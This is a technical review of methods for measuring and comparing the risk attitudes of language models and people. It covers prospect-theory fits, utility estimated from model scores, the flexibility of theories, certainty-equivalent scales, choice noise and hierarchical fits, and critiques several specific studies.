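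More repeats at 9 and 10 would barely narrow the range for a. Buchanan and Foster explain that the information in a reply is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing one of the options. One reply to an evenly balanced question gives about as much information as 25 replies to an otherwise similar question that the model answers the same way 99% of the time. Buchanan and Foster recommend a broad first round of questions, then a second round close to the estimated point of indifference. If our model switched between 9.4 and 9.5, a would have to lie between 0.92 and 0.93.

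### Prospect theory fitted to seven models

Wang and colleagues fitted cumulative prospect theory to language models before testing the effect of replacing numbers with words. They asked each model about the 35 rows of Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen's lists one at a time, in random order, at a temperature of 0.7. They used a power utility function with the same exponent for gains and losses, and Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function with its single parameter γ.

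| | Utility exponent | Weighting γ | Loss aversion λ | Pseudo-R² | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.585 | 0.753 | 0.010 | 0.092 | 0.332 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.534 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.132 | 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.429 | 3.645 | 0.010 | 0.116 | 0.047 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.503 | 0.896 | 1.909 | 0.067 | 0.257 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.598 | 0.867 | 1.213 | 0.225 | 0.161 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.447 | 2.888 | 4.000 | 0.206 | 0.115 |
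| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.495 | 0.814 | 1.499 | 0.225 | 0.134 |
| Vietnamese villagers | 0.670 | 0.685 | 2.630 | – | – |

The mean error is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of replies that chose the safer option. The pseudo-R² compares the fit's log-likelihood with that of a coin toss, and is 0 if the theory does no better and 1 if it predicts every reply with certainty. Wang and colleagues call a fit reliable if the mean error is at most 0.20 and the pseudo-R² at least 0.10. The fits for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B meet neither criterion. The villagers' figures come from Tanaka and colleagues, who used Prelec's weighting function, so the villagers' weighting parameter is not directly comparable with the models'.

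These thresholds are lenient. A pseudo-R² of 0.10 means that the theory assigns the chosen options a geometric mean probability of about 54%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The best fits in the table reach 58%. If every choice share lay between 30% and 70%, a constant prediction of 50% would pass the test of mean error. The maximum pseudo-R² is also below 1 for any agent that answers the same question differently at different times. Even a perfect theory of an agent that splits 70 to 30 on every question would score only 0.12. A better benchmark is the log-likelihood from predicting each question's observed share exactly, since no theory of these choices could exceed it.

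A fit can pass both tests without describing a risk attitude, and the fit for Qwen2.5 7B may be an example. With γ at 3.645, a 10% chance has a weight of about 0.0003, so the fitted theory predicts nearly the same choice whether the prize in the first list is 68 or 1,700. The mean error is below five percentage points, so the model's actual choices probably changed almost as little. The fitted weighting function may therefore reflect the model's weak response to prize size rather than how it weighs probabilities.

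Three of the seven estimates of loss aversion (λ) are at a limit of the search range, 0.010 for Llama and Qwen2.5 7B and 4.000 for GPT-5 mini. A value of 0.010 would mean that a loss matters a hundredth as much as an equal gain. But an estimate at a limit shows only that the likelihood was still rising where the search range ended. This happened with GPT-5 mini even though its overall fit passed. Only the seven rows of the third list contain losses, so the estimate of λ can be far off without much effect on the average error.

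The confidence intervals do not reflect these problems. The interval for Llama's utility exponent is narrow, from 0.578 to 0.592, although the theory misses that model's choice shares by an average of 33 percentage points. Wang and colleagues calculated the intervals with a parametric bootstrap, which assumes that the fitted theory is true. The likelihood also assumes that the replies are independent, but they were not fully independent because each model's prompt included some of its recent decisions.

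Their logit rule also has no free noise scale, which in effect sets τ to 1, so the utility exponent has to account for how decisively a model chooses as well as for its attitude to risk. Suppose that a model takes a sure 40 over a sure 30 only 80% of the time. This choice involves no risk, but the rule can match the 80% only with an exponent of about 0.59, because an exponent of 1 predicts that the model will almost never choose the 30. All seven models' exponents lie between 0.43 and 0.60, and some of that apparent curvature may be noise. Wang and colleagues interpret the exponents as showing slightly weaker risk aversion than people's, but a lower exponent means more sharply curved utility, so at face value the exponents suggest stronger risk aversion than people's.

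The instructions also affected the answers. The open-weight models had to reply without reasoning. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason but were told not to calculate expected values. Wang and colleagues wanted quick, intuitive answers like those economists usually seek from people, and they acknowledge that the restriction may limit the models' abilities. Since newer models seem to rely on expected value without such instructions, the estimates for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably do not describe their ordinary behavior.

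Wang and colleagues conclude that prospect theory fits larger models better, and suggest using models with at least 14 billion parameters if a system depends on the theory. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen has a higher pseudo-R² than the smaller Qwen models, but the 14-billion-parameter one failed both of the paper's tests, and the theory fitted it less well than it fitted the 7-billion-parameter version.

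### Utilities from a model's internal scores

With an open-weight model, a researcher can read the strength of a preference from the scores for "A" and "B", even when the model would give the same answer every time. Buchanan and Foster built their estimator on this. They described each portfolio by its expected return μ and standard deviation SD, both in percent, and assumed the utility

V = μ − ρ(μ² + SD²).

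This is the expected utility of an agent whose utility for a return of x is x − ρx². A positive ρ means risk aversion. The gap between the scores of two portfolios should then be

score gap = κ × (difference in μ) − κρ × (difference in μ² + SD²),

where κ converts utility into score units. The researchers used both orders of each pair to remove position bias from the gaps. An ordinary linear regression on 680 pairs gives the two slopes, κ and −κρ, and dividing the second by the first and reversing the sign gives ρ. The division cancels κ, so a model's decisiveness does not affect the estimate of its risk aversion, as it does in Wang and colleagues' fits.

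For commercial models, whose scores are hidden, they asked about 400 pairs in both orders, usually 20 times each, and fitted the same formula to the choices by maximum likelihood. The last column below converts each estimate into the percentage points of return that the model would give up to cut a portfolio's standard deviation from 30% to 20%, if the portfolio has an expected return of 10%.

| Model | κ | ρ | Return given up |
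|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.311 | 0.0031 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.632 | 0.0033 | 1.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.004 | about 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.004 | about 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.004 | about 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.0045 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.0048 | 2.6 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 0.005 | about 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 | about 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.0079 | 4.5 |
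| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.0091 | 5.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.0114 | 6.7 |

All twelve models were risk averse, with estimates of ρ that differed by a factor of nearly four. For the open-weight models, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in score gaps, partly because the researchers had chosen pairs with large and varied differences. On randomly chosen pairs, it explained 48% to 71%, although the estimates of ρ changed by at most about 12%.

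To check the method, Buchanan and Foster trained a known preference into Llama 3.1 8B and then tried to recover it. They adjusted the model's weights until its score gaps matched those of a target utility function, and they penalized position bias and other inconsistencies. On new pairs of portfolios, the estimate was 0.000087 for a model trained toward ρ = 0.0001 and 0.00456 for one trained toward 0.0045. For three versions trained with κ at 1, 2 and 4, the estimated scales were 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991.

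The recovered values are close enough for any practical purpose, but the paper is wrong to say that both targets lie inside the 95% confidence intervals. The standard errors are 0.000003 and 0.000017, so the targets are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates. The test also used the same quadratic formula to train the preference and to measure it. It confirms that the estimator works when a model has quadratic utility, but doesn't show whether the twelve untrained models do. For Ministral, the fitted utility peaks at a return of 44% and then falls, so a higher return would make the model worse off. Some portfolios had standard deviations as high as 55%, which makes returns above 44% fairly likely.

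These estimates contain no information about probability weighting, because the prompts gave no probabilities. Suppose that a model reads a portfolio as an even chance of a return one standard deviation above or below the average. If its utility is linear and w(0.5) = 0.4, it values the portfolio at

0.4(μ + SD) + 0.6(μ − SD) = μ − 0.2 × SD.

This model would give up 2 percentage points of return to cut the standard deviation from 30% to 20%, about as much as Claude 4.5 Haiku would, even though its utility function has no curvature. The prompts also don't specify the shape of the distribution, so a model may answer as if returns included rare disasters when the researcher meant a bell curve.

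The method is also limited to answers of a single token. When four of the small models reasoned before choosing, Llama 3.1 8B's ρ fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 and Ministral's from 0.0114 to 0.0065, while Gemma 2's rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097 and Qwen3 8B's from 0.0031 to 0.0039. Reasoning therefore changed Llama from more risk averse than Gemma 2 to much less risk averse. The estimates also depend on the wording of the question. With both alternative wordings, Ministral's estimate was 0.0043, which would move it from the most risk-averse end of the table to the middle. The reported standard error of 0.0003 measures only how well the formula fits one wording.

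### Fits that prove little

A close fit is good evidence for a theory only if the theory could have fitted badly. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) measure how well a theory fits by its completeness and how badly it could have fitted by its restrictiveness. Completeness is the share of the achievable improvement in prediction that the theory achieves on real data. It is 0 for a theory that predicts no better than expected value and 1 for one that matches a flexible machine-learning benchmark. To measure restrictiveness, they generate many sets of certainty equivalents that meet only two conditions. Each certainty equivalent lies between the gamble's prizes, and none falls when a prize or the chance of the better prize rises. Restrictiveness is the theory's average squared error when fitted to these invented data, divided by that of expected value. A value near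 0 means that the theory can fit almost any data that meet the two conditions.

The real data come from an experiment in Zurich by Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010), in which 179 people gave 4,459 certainty equivalents for 25 two-outcome gambles. The fitted theories have up to three parameters: the exponent of a power utility function, and the curvature and height of a weighting function.

| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
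|---|---|---|
| Utility, curvature and height | 0.976 | 0.123 |
| Curvature and height | 0.951 | 0.148 |
| Utility and curvature | 0.976 | 0.584 |
| Curvature | 0.685 | 0.737 |
| Utility and height | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Height | 0.266 | 0.269 |
| Utility | 0.249 | 0.852 |

Expected utility with a power function, which varies only the curvature of utility, achieves just a quarter of the possible improvement in prediction. An inverse-S probability weighting curve matters most for predicting people's answers. The full theory predicts almost as well as the benchmark, but its high completeness is not very surprising because it would also have done well on most of the invented data. The version with only utility curvature and weighting curvature predicts people's answers equally well, and its success is more impressive because it could have failed much more easily. Flexibility also depends on more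 than the number of parameters, since varying only the height of the weighting curve is more flexible than varying both utility curvature and weighting curvature, yet predicts people's answers far worse.

The numbers depend on how the researchers generate the invented data. With a different generator, the restrictiveness of the version with utility and curvature fell from 0.584 to 0.498, though the main comparisons held. The researchers also fitted the theories only to the average answer to each gamble, so the results describe a typical person and do not show that one set of parameters describes each individual.

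A flexible method can also provide evidence for a particular theory. Fudenberg and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write programs to predict the certainty equivalents, and let it run and revise its code. The programs were very flexible, with a restrictiveness of just 0.025, and only 10% of those written for the invented data used rank-dependent utility. On the human data, however, the model used it in all ten trials. This evidence for the theory is weaker because the human data are public, so the model may have learned in training which formulas fit them.

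Common statistical criteria can miss such differences in flexibility. Cueva used two theories, each with two parameters, to simulate noisy certainty equivalents for 50 gambles. One was expected utility with a power function of total wealth, and the other combined linear utility with Prelec's weighting function, with both of its parameters free. The table shows how often each criterion picked the theory that produced the data.

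| True theory | AIC and BIC | Cross-validation | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 48% | 68% | 99% |
| Probability weighting | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |

AIC and BIC penalize a theory for its number of parameters, so here they simply chose the closer fit. The weighting function is flexible enough to imitate noisy expected-utility data, and often fitted them better than the true theory did. Cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit, did somewhat better. The last criterion, minimum description length, picks the theory with the smallest value of

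−ln(highest likelihood) + COMP,

where COMP is the logarithm of the theory's highest likelihood summed over every data set that the experiment could have produced (an integral if answers are continuous). It was 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12 for probability weighting.

The penalty depends on the questions as well as the theory. If the payoffs barely vary, changing the curvature of utility has little effect on the predicted answers, so a utility theory can't fit much noise. A narrow range of probabilities limits a weighting theory in the same way. In Cueva's simulations with such questions, the usual criteria tended to favor the theory that remained more flexible. On the Zurich data, description length favored simpler weighting theories over fuller versions of prospect theory, in line with the restrictiveness results.

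### A procedure for fitting

A researcher can find most of these problems before collecting any answers, by running the whole analysis on artificial agents.

1. Simulate agents with known parameters answering the planned questions. They should include A and B, an agent with an inverse-S weighting curve, and one that never wavers. Fit the theory to each and compare the estimates with the truth. Tanaka and colleagues' lists would fail this test for agent B, whose linear utility they report as sharply curved.
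2. Simulate data from each rival theory and check how often the comparison picks the right one. If expected utility wins only half the time on its own data, as with AIC above, the researcher needs different questions or a different criterion.
3. Collect the answers and fit the theory from several starting points, with a free noise scale and a term for position. Flag every estimate at a bound, and calculate profile intervals.
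4. Compare the theory with its rivals on gambles left out of the fit. The rivals should include expected value with noise, power utility alone, weighting alone, and a crude rule such as always taking the safer option.
5. Interpret the parameters only if the theory predicts the new gambles better than the simpler rivals, and the estimates stay similar across wordings.

In the fourth step, the researcher has to leave whole gambles out of the fit. If the fit uses 200 of a model's 256 replies to a question, the other 56 test little more than whether the model repeats itself. The omitted gambles should also be ones on which the rivals disagree. For example, an even chance of 100 or 36 can distinguish A's parameters from B's, but a gamble that pays either a single prize or nothing cannot.

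If a theory fails in the fifth step, the certainty equivalents and choice shares still accurately describe how the model answered those questions. The researcher can report them without a utility or weighting function, and use the theory's errors to look for a better one. For example, a model whose choices do not change as a prize rises from 68 to 1,700 may be ignoring the prize. A follow-up question with two sure amounts would show whether it is.

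## Putting people and models on one scale

Fitted parameters from a person and a language model are comparable only if the two fits share four things:

- Gambles: Wang and colleagues gave models the same numbers that Tanaka and colleagues gave Vietnamese villagers, but in dollars. A prize of 40 meant $40 to the models and 40,000 dong, or about $2.50, to the villagers. The largest prize was $1,700 for the models and about $107 for the villagers, although $107 was 57 to 94 days' pay for a man working the harvest.
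- Formulas: A parameter of 0.5 gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.35 in Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula and 0.43 in Prelec's.
- Noise rule: A fit that fixes the amount of noise, like Wang and colleagues', can give the same agent a different utility exponent from a fit with free noise.
- Signs: With utility written as x^a, a higher a means less risk aversion. Many economists write the same function as x^(1−r)/(1−r), where a higher r means more. Mikaelson and colleagues subtract the certainty equivalent from the expected value in their appendix and do the reverse in their chart of stakes, so a cautious model has a positive premium in one and a negative premium in the other.

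Researchers can't compare raw utilities between agents, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. Rescaling each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because it gives every agent's best outcome a utility of 1, however much or little the agent cares about it.

People and models can be compared on quantities that stay the same when the unit changes, such as certainty equivalents, decision weights and the curvature of utility. For example, the first 50 of a prize of 100 brings 63% of the prize's utility when the utility exponent is 0.670, and 71% when it is 0.495.

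### Converting parameters into certainty equivalents

Those two exponents come from Wang and colleagues' table, where they describe the villagers and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table also gives weighting parameters of 0.685 and 0.814. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, the paper's formulas give

CE = x × w(p)^(1/a).

A 50% chance has a weight of 0.452 for the villagers and 0.485 for Gemini. The villagers' certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of 100 is therefore 100 × 0.452^(1/0.670) = 30.6, and Gemini's is 100 × 0.485^(1/0.495) = 23.2. Gemini's certainty equivalent is lower despite its slightly higher probability weight, because its utility function is more sharply curved.

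The villagers' figures in Wang and colleagues' table differ from those in Tanaka and colleagues' text. The text reports average exponents of 0.59 in the south and 0.63 in the north, with an average Prelec parameter of 0.74 in both. The next table shows the certainty equivalents from each source.

| Gamble | Expected value | Villagers, from Wang's table | Villagers, from Tanaka's averages | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
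|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of 100 | 5 | 3.8 | 2.2–2.8 | 0.65 |
| 50% chance of 100 | 50 | 30.6 | 27.5–29.8 | 23.2 |
| 95% chance of 100 | 95 | 78.0 | 82.8–83.8 | 82.1 |
| 50% chance of 100, otherwise 36 | 68 | 62.3 | 62.6–62.9 | 63.0 |

The model is clearly more risk-averse than people in the first two rows, although Wang and colleagues describe the models' risk aversion as slightly weaker than people's. The difference is largest for the 5% chance, for which Gemini's parameters give a value of about an eighth of the expected value.

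The ranking does not hold for every gamble. For a 95% chance of 100, Gemini is less cautious than the villagers in Wang and colleagues' table and about as cautious as those in Tanaka and colleagues' text. When the low outcome is 36 instead of nothing, all the estimates are within one unit of each other.

The order reverses when gambles include losses. Under the same formulas, an agent accepts a 50-50 gamble that could lose 100 only if it could win at least 100 × λ^(1/a). With the table's loss aversion (λ) of 2.630 for the villagers and 1.499 for Gemini, the required gain is 423 for the villagers and 227 for Gemini. Anyone who calls one of them "more risk-averse" therefore has to specify for which gambles.

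These figures are correct conversions of the published parameters, but they are weak evidence about Gemini because the two fits used different noise rules and the villagers played for money.

### Parameters and simple ratios

Parameters are the most compact scale, but each one describes only part of an agent's caution. Gemini's exponent suggests more caution than the villagers', while its weighting parameter suggests less caution about likely gains, so neither parameter alone predicts how Gemini and the villagers compare on a given gamble.

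Using a single parameter avoids this conflict by treating the other function as a straight line. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) fitted one power utility function to real survey answers and another to the answers two older OpenAI models gave when simulating the respondents. This meets the requirement to use the same formula for people and models, but any difference in probability weighting then shows up as a difference in utility.

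Dividing the certainty equivalent by the expected value requires no fitted function. A 50% chance of 100 is worth 61% of its expected value to the villagers and 46% to Gemini. This ratio adjusts for currency and stake size but not for the spread of the outcomes. The certainty equivalent of an even chance of 85 or 115 can't be below 85, so the risk premium can't exceed 15% of the expected value. For an even chance of 0 or 200, the premium can reach 100%.

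### The premium relative to the spread

Mikaelson and colleagues needed a scale that worked for dollars, teraflops and years of life, with spreads that differed by a factor of six. They decided against fitting a utility function because the literature doesn't support a single stable one for language models. Dividing the premium by the variance would not have worked either, because the result changes when the unit changes from dollars to cents. They used the certainty equivalent's position between the low outcome L and the high outcome H:

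position = (CE − L) / (H − L).

In an even gamble, the expected value is halfway between L and H, and the standard deviation SD is half the distance between them. It follows that

position = 1/2 − (EV − CE) / (2 × SD).

An agent at 0.5 is risk neutral. For every 0.1 below that, the agent gives up a fifth of the gamble's standard deviation to avoid the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman's median student valued an even chance of $100 at $36, which is a position of 0.36.

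If utility is linear, the position equals w(0.5), the decision weight of a 50% chance. It therefore stays the same for every even gamble if an agent's caution comes only from probability weighting, but not if it comes from curved utility. Agents A and B from the earlier examples show the difference:

| Even gamble | A's certainty equivalent | A's position | B's certainty equivalent | B's position |
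|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 200 | 50 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 85 or 115 | 99.4 | 0.48 | 92.5 | 0.25 |

A's position almost doubles when the spread shrinks, although A's utility function does not change. A researcher who found A at 0.25 in a medical scenario with a wide spread and at 0.48 in a financial scenario with a narrow spread might wrongly conclude that A is more cautious about medicine.

The scale works only for even gambles. A risk-neutral agent scores 0.05 on a 5% chance of 100, a score that would mean extreme caution on an even gamble. Using the premium divided by the standard deviation as the score instead gives a risk-neutral agent zero at any probability, but it limits how high scores can go on the 5% gamble. The standard deviation is 21.8 and the premium can't exceed the expected value of 5, so the largest possible score is 0.23. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives up 87% of this gamble's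 expected value but scores only 0.20, while on the 50% gamble it gives up 54% and scores 0.54.

### A numerical baseline

Mikaelson and colleagues first measured each model on bare gambles so that they could separate the effect of a scenario from the effect of its numbers. Their "anchor study" used even gambles in dollars with no story, recipient or purpose. The expected value was $4, $20, $100 or $200, and the standard deviation was 15%, 40%, 70% or 100% of the expected value, giving sixteen combinations. For each model, they then fitted a smooth surface that predicts its position from the expected value and the spread. The effect of a scenario is the model's position in that scenario minus the surface's prediction for a bare gamble with the same numbers.

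The table gives the models' positions at the four corners of the grid. Qwen3-8B is missing because its answers didn't support a baseline.

| Model | $3.40 or $4.60 | $0 or $8 | $170 or $230 | $0 or $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.479 | 0.475 | 0.479 | 0.475 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.479 | 0.475 | 0.479 | 0.475 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.452 | 0.463 | 0.457 | 0.462 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.478 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.431 |
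| Claude Opus 5 | 0.435 | 0.452 | 0.463 | 0.413 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.396 | 0.425 | 0.362 | 0.308 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.386 | 0.402 | 0.346 | 0.342 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.334 | 0.344 | 0.193 | 0.162 |

GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 switched at the first sure amount below the expected value on every list. Mikaelson and colleagues describe them as mildly risk-averse, but a risk-neutral agent that takes the sure amount in a tie could give the same answers.

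Under the usual formulas, which combine power utility with any fixed weighting function, an agent's position stays the same when every payoff is multiplied by the same factor. In the baseline, GLM's position falls from 0.344 to 0.162 when both outcomes of the widest gamble are multiplied by 50, so those formulas can't describe its behavior. At the $4 stake, its position hardly depends on the spread, which looks more like a low decision weight for a 50% chance than curved utility.

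Subtracting a baseline can mislead if the baseline was measured in a different unit. When Llama chose tokens for itself, its certainty equivalent was 10.44 out of 20, a position of 0.52. Interpolating between the corners gives a dollar baseline of about 0.40 for a gamble of that size, so the token game appears to have moved Llama 0.12 toward risk. But Mikaelson and colleagues also ran some bare gambles in tokens, and Llama's position in those was 0.088 higher than in dollars, so most of the 0.12 shift comes from the unit. The difference also measures only how far Llama moved from its baseline. Llama was close to risk neutral in the token game and looked risk seeking only relative to its own cautious baseline.

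Mikaelson and colleagues tested only models. To compare models with people using this method, a researcher would have to give both groups the bare gambles, so as to measure each scenario's effect on people from a human baseline.

### Choice rates and percentiles

Researchers can also skip certainty equivalents and compare how often each agent picks a given option. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik did this in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) with 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. They varied the order, framing and presentation of three pairs of gambles, and asked each model about each version ten times. They measured similarity mainly by the correlation between two agents' choice rates across the versions.

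A correlation ignores differences in level. If people take the gamble 20%, 30% and 40% of the time in three versions and a model takes it 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the correlation is 1. Ge and colleagues also report the mean squared difference between the rates, which captures differences in level but penalizes a model for giving the same answer every time it sees a version. Suppose 40%, 45%, 55% and 60% of people take the gamble in four versions. A model that always sides with the majority has a mean squared difference of 0.18, while a coin toss has one of 0.006 and so counts as more humanlike.

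Both measures depend heavily on the questions. In Ge and colleagues' data, people's choices correlated at only 0.14 with those of an agent that maximizes expected payoff. The researchers attribute this to the gambles, which they picked because people were likely to depart from that rule on them. Easier gambles, with one option far better than the other, would have raised the correlation for both people and models.

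The easiest result to explain to a user is a percentile in the human distribution, such as "this assistant is more cautious than 90% of people". But a percentile doesn't show how far a model falls outside the human range, since all models more cautious than the most cautious person get the same score. It also depends on how precisely the researcher measured each person. Suppose that people's true certainty equivalents for some gamble average 40, with a standard deviation of 10, and that two measurements of the same person correlate at 0.55, as they did for the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study. Measurement error then widens the observed distribution to a standard deviation of about 13.5. A model with a precisely measured certainty equivalent of 20 is more cautious than 98% of people but appears more cautious than only 93%.

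### A hundred replies are not a hundred people

If 60 out of 100 people choose a gamble, the split may come from differences between people, from variation in each person's choices when the same question is repeated, or from both. Echenique and Tserenjigmid distinguish these two sources of randomness in choice data. If one model chooses the gamble in 60 out of 100 replies, the split can only come from variation in its own choices, because all the replies come from one agent. More replies give a better estimate of that model's tendency, but no information about other models.

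Wang and colleagues collected 8,960 replies per model in each condition, many more than the 181 villagers gave. But for a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models, and even that number overstates the evidence if several models come from the same family.

Treating a group as one agent can also distort measures of behavior. Ge and colleagues define decisiveness as the average share of choices that go to the more popular option. The models scored higher than people on this measure. But if 60 out of 100 people always choose the gamble and the other 40 always refuse it, the group scores 0.6 although every member is perfectly decisive. Asking each person the same question several times would show how much of the gap comes from disagreement between people.

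The right unit of comparison depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know how cautious an assistant is should treat the model as one agent and compare its replies with repeated answers from individual people. When the model stands in for a survey sample, each reply counts as one respondent, and the spread of the replies should match the spread between people. A model that always gives the average person's answer would not reproduce that spread.

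### Averages that describe nobody

Suppose that half of a group are optimists with w(p) = √p and half are pessimists with w(p) = p², and that everyone has linear utility. Their certainty equivalents for a chance of 100 are as follows:

| Chance of 100 | Optimists | Pessimists | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.6 | 1.0 | 16.3 |
| 50% | 70.7 | 25.0 | 47.9 |
| 90% | 94.9 | 81.0 | 87.9 |

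The average is above the expected value at 10% and below it at 50% and 90%, which is the inverse-S pattern that most studies report for people. It crosses the diagonal at 0.38, close to the usual human estimate. But nobody in the group has an inverse-S weighting function, so a model that matched the averages would not resemble any of them.

Averaging does not explain every inverse-S curve in real data, since 22 of Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students individually showed the fourfold pattern. But a researcher can rule averaging out only by fitting each person's choices separately or modeling the differences between people.

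Einsiedler makes the same distinction when judging theories. A range of parameter values can express uncertainty about one representative person, in which case the theory should predict the typical answer. It can also describe a population whose members differ, in which case the theory should predict the whole distribution of answers. When the ranges were drawn from earlier studies and taken to describe a population, expected utility and the disappointment-based theory could not produce as much variety as the participants showed.

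### Noise that looks like a risk attitude

Suppose that P values a 50% chance of 100 at 30 and Q values it at 20, so Q is more risk-averse. P's choices are also more consistent, with a noise scale of 2 in money units, compared with 20 for Q. Offered a sure 40 instead of the gamble, P takes it 99% of the time and Q only 73%, so P looks more cautious. Offered a sure 10, Q takes it 38% of the time and P almost never does, so Q looks more cautious. Many frontier models resemble P, and people often resemble Q. Comparing how often people and models choose the sure amount can therefore make either group look more cautious, depending on which sure amounts the researcher offers.

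Even with equal noise, choice rates can rank risk aversion in the wrong order if the noise is in units of utility, because a lower exponent shrinks differences in utility. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) examines cases in which a more risk-averse person, with the same noise, chooses the risky option more often. If two expected utility maximizers have exponents of 0.5 and 0.2 and a noise scale of 1, the second is far more risk-averse and values a 50% chance of 100 at only 3, compared with 25 for the first. But the second chooses a sure 45 over that gamble 71% of the time, compared with 85% for the first.

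An obvious remedy is to estimate each agent's noise separately, but the paper shows that this doesn't solve the problem, even if the estimate assumes no particular shape for the noise. In the following table, the more risk-averse agent has half as much noise:

| Choice | Takes the sure amount: a = 0.5, τ = 1 | Takes the sure amount: a = 0.2, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 4.5, or a 50% chance of 10 | 63% | 75% |
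| Sure 45, or a 50% chance of 100 | 85% | 85% |
| Sure 450, or a 50% chance of 1,000 | 99.6% | 94% |

The order is now right for small stakes but reverses at large ones, and changing the noise only moves the stake at which this happens. *Risk Aversion Reversals* recommends utility formulas under which a more risk-averse agent always chooses the safer option more often.

*Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) argues that such behavior is not always a flaw. Expecting more cautious people to choose the safer option more often assumes that they also prefer it more strongly, which need not be true. For example, two gambles might each have a 10% chance of paying nothing. The first otherwise pays 50, and the second otherwise pays 20 or 80 with equal chances. A moderately cautious person may clearly prefer the first. An extremely cautious person cares mostly about the chance of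 getting nothing, which is the same in both gambles, so their preference for the first is weak and noise can easily overturn it.

Researchers can compare people and models without settling this dispute, because an agent's certainty equivalent does not depend on how strongly it prefers one option over the other elsewhere on the list. Putting the noise in money units, as described in the previous section, also ensures that if two agents have the same noise, the one with the lower certainty equivalent takes a given sure amount more often.

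### A hierarchical fit

A hierarchical fit estimates individual people and the distribution they come from at the same time. Each person i has a set of parameters θᵢ, made up of the logarithms of the utility exponent, the two weighting parameters and the noise in money units. The fit assumes that

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, Σ),

where μ describes the middle of the population and Σ describes how much people differ and which parameters go together. The choices determine θᵢ, μ and Σ jointly, through the same likelihood as in a fit to one agent.

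The fit pulls uncertain individual estimates toward the population's average. In the earlier example, where measurements correlate at 0.55, a person who scores 20 when the average is 40 gets an estimate of 40 − 0.55 × 20 = 29. The estimated standard deviation of true certainty equivalents is close to 10 instead of 13.5, which corrects the percentile of a precisely measured model.

Models should use the same utility, weighting and noise formulas but stay outside the human distribution. Including them would pull their estimates toward the human average and make them look more humanlike than they are. Each model instead gets its own parameters, plus a deviation for each wording of the prompt:

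θ(model, wording) = θ(model) + deviation(wording).

The spread of these deviations shows how much of an apparent difference between models and people could come from the choice of prompt. Human participants should also see several of the wordings, because some may change their answers too.

Before using the fitted distribution, the researcher should simulate people from it and compare the spread of their answers with the spread of real people's answers. If the simulated people are too alike, as in Einsiedler's test of expected utility, the percentiles will be wrong even if the average fits.

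### What to report

No single scale is enough, so a report should give certainty equivalents first and the other measures beside them:

| Measure | People | Each model |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Number of people, recruitment and payment | Version, settings and number of wordings |
| Answers | Repeats per person and question | Repeats per wording and question, with refusals |
| Certainty equivalents for 5%, 50% and 95% chances, and for a gamble with a low outcome above zero | Median and the range for the middle 80% of people | Estimate and the range across wordings |
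| Position on bare even gambles | Median for each stake and spread | Estimate for each stake and spread |
| Gain needed to accept an even chance of losing 100 | Median and range | Estimate and range |
| Noise in money units | Within one person | Within one wording |
| Utility and weighting parameters | Population average and spread, with formulas | Estimates from the same formulas |
| Place among people | – | Percentile, and distance from the median person |

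The published averages for the villagers and Gemini 2.5 Flash are enough to calculate typical certainty equivalents and the gain needed to offset a loss. They can't be used to compare noise, because Tanaka and colleagues' method assumed there was none and Wang and colleagues fixed its scale. Calculating the model's percentile among the villagers would require the rows where each villager switched options, and preferably a second set of answers from the same villagers.

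## What matched comparisons of people and models have found

Few studies have given people and language models the same questions. Ge and colleagues used described gambles, and *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* used simulations of three jobs. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used psychological tests of betting and learning.

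| Study | Models | People | Tasks | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 20, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 360 in the United States | Choosing between two options | Correlation between choice rates |
| *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* | 6, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | Flying a drone, triaging patients, investing | How boldly an agent acts at a given level of reported risk |
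| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 | 360 at two Chinese universities, 120 per test | Betting on colors, learning which cards pay, sorting cards | Parameters of a different fitted model for each test |

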